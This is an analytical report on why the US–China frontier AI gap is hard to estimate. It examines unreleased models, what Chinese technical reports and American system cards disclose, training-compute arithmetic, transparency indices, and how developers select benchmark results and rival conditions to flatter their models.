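# Observing a Rival's AI Progress: Secrecy, Disclosure and the US–China Gap

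## Why a rival's AI progress is hard to observe

The most capable AI comes mainly from companies in the United States and China, and people in each country try to judge how advanced the other's is. They usually describe the gap as the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones, or the percentage by which they score lower. Estimates published during 2026 range from almost no gap to most of a year. The estimates vary partly because analysts measure different things, and analysts cannot observe much of what they would like to measure.

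The comparison concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can write, program, do mathematics and much else. Developers often train frontier models on the largest datasets and with the most computing power available, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The date matters because newer models quickly overtake older ones. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world on one independent index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

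In late 2026 the main American developers are Anthropic (whose models are called Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok). The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), ByteDance (Doubao) and Z.ai (GLM), which was formerly called Zhipu AI. Tencent, MiniMax and Xiaomi also build large models.

### From training to release

A developer first creates a base model in a long training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it processes information. The developer then trains the base model further to make it good at particular tasks and to stop it from doing harmful ones. Staff test the new model and may use it inside the company before the developer releases it, often in steps. Moonshot, for example, opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and let anyone download its parameters eleven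 days later.

Outsiders can clearly see only that last stage. In late November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and anyone could try it. Z.ai was also training the much larger GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and had fallen behind schedule. The public knows this only because people familiar with the matter spoke anonymously to reporters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An analyst counting releases that week would have recorded a new Chinese flagship but missed the larger model and its delay.

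A country's public frontier is the best models its developers have released for others to use. Its internal frontier is the best models they have working, whether released or not. The internal frontier is never behind the public one, and its lead depends on how long developers hold models back.

Lag is the number of months since the leader first had a model as capable as the follower's best model today. This is hard to measure from outside. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released some eight months earlier, and so put the lag at about eight months. But OpenAI had GPT-5 working before its release, and counting from that earlier date would lengthen the lag. DeepSeek may also have had a better, unreleased model, which would shorten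 it. Nobody outside the two companies could make either correction with confidence. Published figures therefore nearly always measure the lag between the best released models.

### Open and closed developers

The two countries' developers also differ in how they release models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or partners, or not at all. Leading Chinese developers mostly release open-weight models, along with detailed papers on how they built them. Leading American developers mostly sell access to closed models and sometimes limit their strongest systems to internal use or chosen partners.

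Both habits have commercial reasons. Closed models bring in subscriptions, business licences and usage fees, while open ones let Chinese developers enlist programmers around the world to test and improve their work, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The Chinese government also backs open development. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to the shortage of advanced chips that American export controls have caused. The answer bears on how long American analysts can count on this openness.

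For now, Chinese models are easier to study from abroad than American ones. An American laboratory can download a Chinese model, run it on its own machines and test it for as long as it likes. A Chinese laboratory can at most send questions to an American model through the company's service, which offers only a version with safeguards on. When the American and British governments tested American closed models for hacking ability in July 2026, they did so with the safeguards off to measure the models' full ability.

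The pattern has exceptions, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists in a table of models by country and type of access. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models, including the large Qwen3-Max, only as a service, and OpenAI and Google have both published weights for some of their models. But these American open models reveal little about the American frontier. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before the closed GPT-5 in August 2025, and the open model scored about nine points lower on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score. That gap is slightly larger than the average gap between the best open and the best closed models in 2026.

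### Four obstacles

Anyone estimating the US–China gap has to deal with unreleased models, withheld research, selective reporting of results and deliberate signalling. These obstacles are separate, so an analyst who overcomes one may still be hindered by the others.

Comparisons of public test scores leave out unreleased models. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, argued in January 2026 that the US–China gap might be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models that public test results could not reflect. He said this while Chinese models were visibly gaining in the rankings. As head of research at a rival firm, Tang is better placed than most to guess, but he was still guessing, because he has no access to OpenAI's or Google's internal models.

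Research is even harder to observe, since a company can use a new training method for months without selling anything that reveals it. American developers have strong reasons to keep their training know-how, computing system designs and data composition as trade secrets. A rival who knew them could both assess the current model and forecast the next one. Chinese developers' openness about research is also limited. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report, none of which included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

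Developers also choose which test results to publish. On the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models) that DeepSeek reported for V4, the model looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which were private, it looked comparable to a model that was eight months old. The choice of tests was enough to produce that difference, so DeepSeek need not have falsified anything. CAISI reran one of the reported tests and got the same result, and DeepSeek conceded in its own paper that V4 trailed the best models by roughly three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out.

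Some of the statements companies make about their AI progress are meant to impress. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The company was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong at the time, so it had an interest in being believed. Z.ai said that GLM-5.4 matched models three or four times its size when its own model of that size was late. Either claim may be true, but a company with a weak model would have had the same reasons to make it. A company may also benefit from understating its progress, for instance if it wants more state support or less attention from American regulators.

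### Estimates that do not agree

Three figures from 2026 show where this leaves a reader who simply wants to know the size of the gap.

- The best Chinese models were around 3 percent behind their American rivals after a DeepSeek release in September, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the state-owned China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).
- The best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, Epoch AI calculated in May.
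- China's best models were about eight months behind, CAISI concluded, also in May.

Timing explains only a little of this disagreement, since Epoch and CAISI published within the same month. The percentages also disagree. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May, while Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March. Fortune (2026) explained that the Stanford figure was the gap between just two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and China's Dola-Seed 2.0, on one popular ranking.

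The two organisations reached different answers, four months and eight, using different sets of tests. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but that does not explain the difference. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's table for those months are Chinese, so China's best models, open or closed, cannot have been further behind on Epoch's index than the open ones were. Epoch AI also compared the countries directly over a longer period and found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

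The size of the gap also depends on the kind of work. In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI in a public comparison of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI reported in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was well behind in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Both results can be right, but a reader who saw only one would have misjudged the model.

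### Who needs the estimate

Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that estimates putting China six to 12 months behind had reassured American policymakers until Kimi K3 appeared. Within days, President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models. People use such estimates for different purposes, and an error that is harmless to one user can be serious for another.

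Officials who run export controls want to know whether the controls work. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. For judging such a rule, the change in the gap between American and Chinese models matters more than its size. Officials may keep an ineffective rule if they underrate Chinese models, or scrap an effective one if they overrate them. Causes are also hard to separate. One of the sources in The Business Times blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, and said that the new chip rule could delay it further. If the gap grows in 2027, the chip rule, the defences or both could be the reason.

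For a military, the dangerous mistake is to underrate a rival. It has to consider the strongest model the rival could use in a conflict, even if that model has not been released. An estimate of the overall gap is of little help, because the gap in hacking may differ from the gap in general ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in cyber capabilities, while Epoch's overall estimate in May had been four months. UK AISI had estimated four to seven months in July. China is worried too. In September its state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses in software.

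Companies that buy AI can mostly ignore labs' unreleased models because they can't buy them. Their most likely mistake is paying for a lead that makes no difference to their work. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98 percent of customers, an advantage of 1 or 2 percent does not justify a price 10 to 20 times higher. Investors are more exposed because some American AI companies have valuations close to a trillion dollars, which rest partly on the belief that their lead will last. DeepSeek's R1 model upset stock markets around the world in January 2025 by casting doubt on that belief.

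Misjudging the US lead over China can hinder an agreement on AI safety. American leaders may see no need to bargain if they think the lead is long, or may refuse any limit that could endanger it if they think it is a matter of weeks. Before President Xi Jinping's expected visit to Washington in September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University described the gap to the Associated Press as "narrow and fragile". Negotiators also need to know about labs' most advanced internal models more than anyone else does, because a limit on developing dangerous models would have to cover those that no outsider has seen.

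## Reading the technical reports of Chinese and American developers

After a model is released, the easiest evidence to get about it is what its developer has written. Chinese developers publish detailed papers called technical reports. American developers of closed models usually publish system cards instead, which cover a model's abilities, risks and safeguards but include little about training. An analyst in Washington can therefore learn more about how DeepSeek makes its models than an analyst in Beijing can learn about how OpenAI does, because OpenAI's system cards mostly describe testing.

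### What an analyst looks for

Most Chinese reports begin with the architecture, the arrangement of a model's parts. The leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts, networks divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which work on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, those used for each token, determine most of the computation. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for V4 Pro. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion and 104 billion for K3. K3 has less than twice as many total parameters as V4 Pro but more than twice as many active ones, so comparing the totals understates the difference in computation per token.

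Outsiders can check an open model's architecture because its weights come with a configuration file. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models retrieve earlier text, uses the file for Moonshot's K3 to count 93 layers. Of these, 69 keep a running summary of fixed size, and 24 can look back at any part of the text, which takes more computation. Moonshot had used almost the same ratio of the two types in Kimi-Linear-48B, an earlier model with one fifty-eighth as many parameters, so people who read its minor releases closely had already seen part of the flagship's design.

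DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and Moonshot trained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). These training data volumes are useful mainly for estimating computing power, as in the DeepSeek-V3 example below.

Developers disclose chips and training hours less often. DeepSeek's account of V4's training set-up gives learning rates and batch sizes but no chip count or hours. Readers can also infer too much from a statement about chips. *GLM-5* (2026) describes adapting Z.ai's model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, from low-level code up to the software that serves users. This is good evidence that GLM-5 can run on Chinese chips, but it does not establish that Z.ai trained the model on them, which is what an export-control official would most like to know.

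Reports give more detail about reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and training favours those that beat the group's average. It trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one final model to imitate more than ten of them. This is distillation from DeepSeek's own models, not a rival's. Moonshot did much the same for K3, with nine specialists covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. That two competitors chose the same method suggests it works, though they also read each other's papers. The article traces several of K3's components to earlier DeepSeek work.

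Sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in which models practise tasks, and the number a developer uses gives a rough idea of the scale of its work. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and evaluating K3. DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands at once on a single cluster. We can't use these figures to rank the two companies, because the first is a running total and the second is a capacity, but both suggest heavy investment in models that act on their own.

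Developers often put their evaluation settings in footnotes. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that the company always tested K3 at maximum reasoning effort, often inside its own harness (the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps). Moonshot took some rivals' scores from public leaderboards instead of running the tests itself. The footnotes also show that the choice of harness made almost no difference on the coding test DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with another. The next section considers whether the scores are right.

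Accounts of failed experiments are perhaps the most valuable part of these reports, since a company gains little by inventing them. DeepSeek reports that V4's training had repeated loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error), and that returning to an earlier saved version did not stop them from recurring. It found two remedies but says it does not fully understand why they work. It also reports that the V4 Pro base model scored 59.2 on the programming test BigCodeBench, below the older V3.2's 63.9. Diogenes explains in the study notes *Kimi K3* (2026) that Moonshot trained K3's image-processing part from scratch because starting from an existing model made training unstable. But most of these are problems that the developers went on to solve. DeepSeek's first report on R1, in January 2025, was unusual in describing two approaches that had not worked.

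### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's report on V3, from December 2024, contained enough to estimate both the computing power and the cost of the final training run. The usual rule is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 counts arithmetic operations. For each token, an active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

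6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules at the time. DeepSeek had 2,048 of them, so the work would have taken about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the cost came to $5.576 million.

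Readers can also check the two sets of figures against each other. Pre-training, the long first stage, took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. Dividing the operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is an ordinary rate and roughly a third of the H800's maximum speed at the 16-bit precision common in training. A rate above the maximum would have meant at least one figure was wrong. The check can't prove that DeepSeek counted its hours honestly, but it rules out a wild understatement.

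The $5.576 million was the cost of one successful training run at rental prices. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. At $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would have cost about $60 million.

Many readers missed the exclusions. When DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending, as if it were the price of the whole programme. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The number did reflect a real achievement, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the reasons technical commentators gave for R1's cost-effectiveness: its architecture, its reliance on reinforcement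 learning, and engineering under the pressure of export controls. But none of these reasons implies that a newcomer could have done the same for $5.6 million.

DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when it published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. It reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000 and used 512 H800 chips, and that it had also run preparatory experiments on Nvidia A100s. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose. Some headlines then gave $294,000 as the cost of R1. This repeated the earlier mistake with a smaller number, because the figure excluded the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on.

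The same rule gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about three times the figure for V3. If DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro on H800s at V3's speed, it would have needed about 7.9 million chip-hours, or $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. The hardware is a guess. The true figure is probably higher, because the rule leaves out failed runs, reinforcement learning and the extra work of processing long texts.

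Moonshot's launch post for K3 doesn't give the number of training tokens, so the computing used to train it can't be calculated exactly. If Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2, the training took about 1 × 10²⁵ operations, and if it used as many as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, about twice that. Models trained with the same amount of computing can also differ in capability. Moonshot puts K3's scaling efficiency, roughly what it gets from a given amount of computing, at about 2.5 times K2's. *China Focus* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported this as an increase of 250 percent, which would make it 3.5 times K2's.

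### What American system cards contain

The table compares the documents for two Chinese models from 2026 with three American cards from the second half of 2025. The K3 column combines Moonshot's launch post with published details of its technical report.

| Item | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | In detail | In detail | A router and several models; no internals | Not stated | Mixture of experts; no details |
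| Parameters (total / active) | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Training data | 33 trillion tokens; kinds of text | No token count in launch post | Kinds of source | Kinds of source | Kinds of source |
| Chips and hours | Neither in the training set-up | Neither in launch post | Neither | Neither | Google's own chips; no count or hours |
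| Reinforcement learning | Algorithm and stages | Nine specialists, then one model | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Loss spikes and remedies | Unstable image component | None on training | Faults in behaviour, not in training runs | None on training |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | No section | None in launch post | Extensive | Extensive | Summary, with a separate report |

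An analyst can't apply the compute rule to any of the three American models because the cards omit both inputs. The cards are more informative on the last item. OpenAI and Anthropic describe at length how they tested whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and those results are directly relevant to what a rival military would want to know.

Nationality explains only part of the pattern, since American developers have been fairly open about the models they give away. OpenAI's model card for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave the total and active parameters and a training time of 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. In 2024 Meta published a long report on its open Llama 3 models, which disclosed that training the largest took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than ten times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Still, Alibaba disclosed the total parameters and training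 token count of Qwen3-Max in 2025 even though it kept the weights closed. The leading American companies disclosed less about their own closed models.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, as AIgazine reported. These results seem at first to contradict the table, because DeepSeek scored slightly below OpenAI even though it had published how to build its model and OpenAI had not.

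The index measures transparency to the public, and a rival's analyst needs only part of what it covers. It includes how companies train their models, but also matters such as environmental impact, risk control and who depends on their systems. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water use. The article also says that openness does not guarantee transparency. A company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about its data or its users.

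The way the researchers gathered the scores may also have biased them. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers compiled those for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic. Companies that take part can volunteer facts that an outsider would miss. But Anthropic did not submit a report and still scored highest of the six, so this can't explain much of the ranking. A bigger problem for anyone using the index now is that its models are out of date. It compares DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 with Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and all five developers have since released newer models.

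The individual indicators are more useful than the total score for judging the US–China gap, because a company could raise its score by twenty points without disclosing anything that would help a rival estimate its next model.

### What even a detailed report omits

DeepSeek says it trained V4 on mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other material, and partly explains how it filtered them. It does not list the sources or say how much came from each. Developers have a legal reason to be vague about this, because much of the text is under copyright, and a commercial reason, because a good mixture of data is hard to work out but easy to copy.

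Technical reports seldom establish whether a developer trained on a rival's outputs. DeepSeek disclosed more than most companies have in its *Nature* statement, but that statement concerned the web pages used to train the base model, not everything DeepSeek did afterwards. The American accusations of distillation rest on other evidence, which a later section covers.

The technical reports also omit total research spending, which financial filings can help estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai have both disclosed what they spend on computing, and Epoch AI compared those amounts with the estimated cost of their final training runs. It matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for research several months before the results come out. Epoch had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI and found that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments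 and other work rather than final training runs. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, is privately owned and publishes no such accounts, so its spending is among the hardest to estimate.

Finally, a report describes a finished model, so Z.ai's papers could not have revealed the delay to GLM-5.5. Reports do contain hints of what may come next. For instance, DeepSeek notes that V4's number format runs no faster on existing chips but could be about a third more efficient on future ones. This might indicate the hardware DeepSeek expects to use, or it might be a passing remark.

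### Why Chinese developers publish and American ones do not

Recruitment is one explanation for Chinese openness. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that publishing earns respect and attracts talent, and that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast. The recruitment motive is plausible for a small company competing with Alibaba and ByteDance for engineers, and it fits the reports' style, since they are full of detail that only other engineers would want.

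The desire for wide adoption explains why Chinese developers release free weights better than it explains why they publish papers. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Moonshot had another reason to let other companies run K3. A shortage of computing power forced it to pause new subscriptions that month, and a developer that can't serve all its potential customers loses less by giving its model away.

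Reputation matters most to companies that foreign buyers have little reason to trust. Releasing a model's weights makes its developer's claims easier to believe, because anyone can run the model and test those claims.

State policy is the hardest motive to establish. Xinhua presented open models as a challenge to a "closed" Western approach that lets a few companies and nations monopolise AI, but official approval does not show that the state caused companies to publish. Alibaba kept its Max models closed from 2023 until the summer of 2026, apparently without being forced to open them, which would be odd if the state required openness. State support probably makes publishing more attractive to companies that already had their own reasons to do it.

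American companies give competition and safety as their main reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited both in its GPT-4 report of March 2023, when it declined to describe the model's size, hardware, data or training method. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, and that safety would become more important later. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used OpenAI's refusal as an example of the industry becoming less transparent.

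That ordering still seems right for most of what the cards leave out. Safety is a strong argument for withholding weights, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the weights back. It is a weaker argument for withholding a token count, which would help a rival company far more than a terrorist. As a reason for secrecy, national security falls somewhere between safety and commercial interest. A training method that saves computing power would be worth most to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips, so an American company that keeps one secret protects both its own business and its country's lead. Outsiders usually can't tell which of the two it meant to protect.

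### Are Chinese developers closing their best models?

For a while, Alibaba seemed to be moving away from open models. It had always kept its largest Qwen models, the Max series, closed, and in 2026 it extended the practice to other models. Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max all had closed weights, while smaller models remained free to download. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* described this as a continuing shift from open to closed. An American analyst could reasonably have concluded that the best source of information about Chinese AI was starting to disappear.

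Alibaba then reversed itself and announced that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* reported the announcement, noting that Alibaba had never opened a Max model before. The weights were out by mid-August 2026, less than a month after Moonshot released K3's. Alibaba may have been responding to K3, since a closed model is harder to sell when a similar one is free, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

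The licences have become more restrictive. Alibaba released earlier open models under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that Alibaba wrote its own terms for Qwen3.8-Max, with a $50 million revenue threshold for businesses that compete with it in hosting models or selling coding assistants. Moonshot also wrote its own licence for K3, which is more restrictive than the terms on the software it released alongside the model. These conditions matter to a cloud company that wants to sell access to the models, but they make little difference to a government laboratory that wants to download and test one, so for now the analyst has lost almost nothing. But both companies now want to earn more from their best models, and Alibaba has already shown that it will keep a flagship model closed when it thinks it can earn more that way.

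## Checking the benchmark scores that developers choose to report

Most readers of a technical report or launch post look first at the benchmark scores. True scores can mislead, so a developer rarely needs to invent them. It can choose which tests to show and which rivals to include, test many versions of a model and publish the best result, or let the model work for longer than a customer would. It can also train the model on the test itself or on similar tasks. All of these practices leave evidence, though some are much easier to detect than others.

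Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a good example because its footnotes are detailed. Its main table compares K3 with five other models on 35 tests, counting a test twice if the models took it both with and without tools. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot AI wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall. A day later Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, also ranked K3 third behind those two. So Moonshot got the order right, but its scores are a less reliable measure of the gaps between the models.

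### Choosing the tests

A developer can run a hundred tests and publish only the thirty that make its model look good. Readers can find the subjects it left out by comparing its table with those that rivals publish. As scaling01 pointed out, Moonshot's table had no tests of hacking, biology or working with very long texts, and little serious mathematics. Of its 35 tests, 24 were vision tests or agentic tests (in which a model works through many steps with tools).

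Epoch AI soon tested K3 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems. K3 solved about 39 percent, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The gaps in Moonshot's own table are all much smaller. K3 was also well behind in hacking when the British and American governments tested it.

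But a developer that leaves out a test isn't always hiding a weakness. Later in July Moonshot AI published a longer table that included two results it had previously left out. K3 scored 74.7 on a long-text test, the highest of the six models, but on CritPt, a set of research problems in physics, it scored 23.4 to Sol's 32.3. When a subject is missing from a developer's table, it makes sense to treat the model's ability in it as unknown and look for someone else's test.

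Tests written by the developer deserve extra suspicion, since it knows what its model is good at. Moonshot wrote three of the 35 tests, but K3 came first on none of them, which suggests that Moonshot did not design them to make K3 win.

### Choosing the rivals and their conditions

Comparing a model with outdated rivals is the easiest trick to catch, because a reader only has to look up the release dates. Moonshot compared K3 with recent models, including OpenAI's Sol, released a week before K3, and Anthropic's Fable 5, released about five weeks before. It left out Google's models, even though it used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade one of the tests. The omission probably concealed little, since scaling01 found Google's models already behind the best Chinese ones on Artificial Analysis's index.

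The rival models' test conditions affected the results more. Fable 5's column is labeled "with fallback". When Fable 5 refuses a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, so part of Fable 5's score may come from Opus's answers. In a later version of the post, Moonshot AI disclosed that this had happened on 35 percent of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs on which K3 had beaten Fable 5 by 42 to 35.

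Something similar happened on Moonshot's own programming test, where K3 scored 72.9 and Sol 64.8. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking blocked Sol on ten of the 80 tasks. If Moonshot counted those as zeros, Sol averaged about 74 on the other 70, which is higher than K3's average on all 80. Refusals are a real defect for customers, but scoring them as zeros understates what American companies can do, because OpenAI and Anthropic can run their own models without the safeguards.

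K3's other two wins over Fable 5 in programming are also shaky. On Terminal-Bench, K3 led by 88.3 to 84.6 at launch, but the later table lists Fable 5 at 88.0. On ProgramBench, K3 led by one point, but Moonshot tested K3 itself and took Fable 5's score from the testing company Vals AI. Some revisions favoured K3. Its score on Toolathlon, a test of using software tools, rose from 73.2 to 76.5, moving it from behind Opus 4.8 to just ahead. Dated copies of these tables are worth keeping because developers revise them and commentators continue to quote the first version.

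### Giving the model more computing effort

A model usually does better if it can reason for longer or try more than once. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem 20 percent of the time. If a test allows five attempts and counts any success, the same model's expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. These settings appear in the labels and footnotes as "max" or "high" effort, the number of attempts, or "pass@5", which means that one success in five attempts is enough.

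In its table, Moonshot labels the columns for K3 and its rivals "max", except GPT-5.5's, which it labels "xhigh". Each company decides how much computing its own maximum allows, so models with the same label may use different amounts. The blogger thezvi argued in *On Kimi K3* that K3 typically used many more tokens at this setting than Fable 5 or Sol did in similar tests.

Independent testers often publish token counts and costs, which help to check this. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, against $1.04 for Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, so K3's third place was not the result of far higher spending. K3 may still have used more computing than the other models, because the companies set their own prices.

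Smaller settings can also decide a close result. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Moonshot had K3 compress its notes as they grew long, a method it took from Anthropic's tests. K3 scored 91.2, ahead of Sol's 90.4. When Moonshot ran the test without compression, K3 scored 90.4, the same as Sol.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Selection can also happen before anyone outside sees a score. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public ranking on which users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. K3 led Fable 5 by 48 points in front-end coding, which means voters would prefer K3's work about 57 percent of the time.

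*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased variants and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had ten on the site in early 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller company that competes on the same ranking, so they had an interest in the outcome. They also gathered first-hand evidence by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

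LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the difference between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. It added that any company could submit as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting. The point about noise is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise is what allows a company to benefit from picking the highest of many scores.

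How much it benefits depends on the spread of the scores. If a company tests N equally good variants, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in each score, the best score will on average be too high by about:

- 1.5σ for 10 variants
- 2σ for 27 variants

The margins of error for the identical copies were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 such copies would score about 20 points too high. More votes per variant would shrink this error. Singh and colleagues reported larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives about 100 points from ten variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. An unsigned reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, put the effect at no more than a tenth of what they claimed and objected that their assumed spread had determined the result. That objection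 seems fair for identical variants, but real variants differ in quality as well as luck, so their scores spread more widely.

Picking the variant that users like best is also a reasonable way to develop a product, as long as the company then releases that variant. In 2025, Arena did not guarantee that companies would do so. Arena (2026) published a policy in April that requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested before release is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if they differ. A company could still comply with this policy after testing many variants and choosing the best one.

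Outsiders can sometimes see signs of the practice. Google took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it with another version on the 21st. No company develops a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once. On an ordinary benchmark, outsiders can check how many runs are behind a score. Moonshot averaged three runs for nearly all its vision tests, which leaves less room for luck than reporting a single run. Developers almost never disclose how many candidate models they tried before settling on one.

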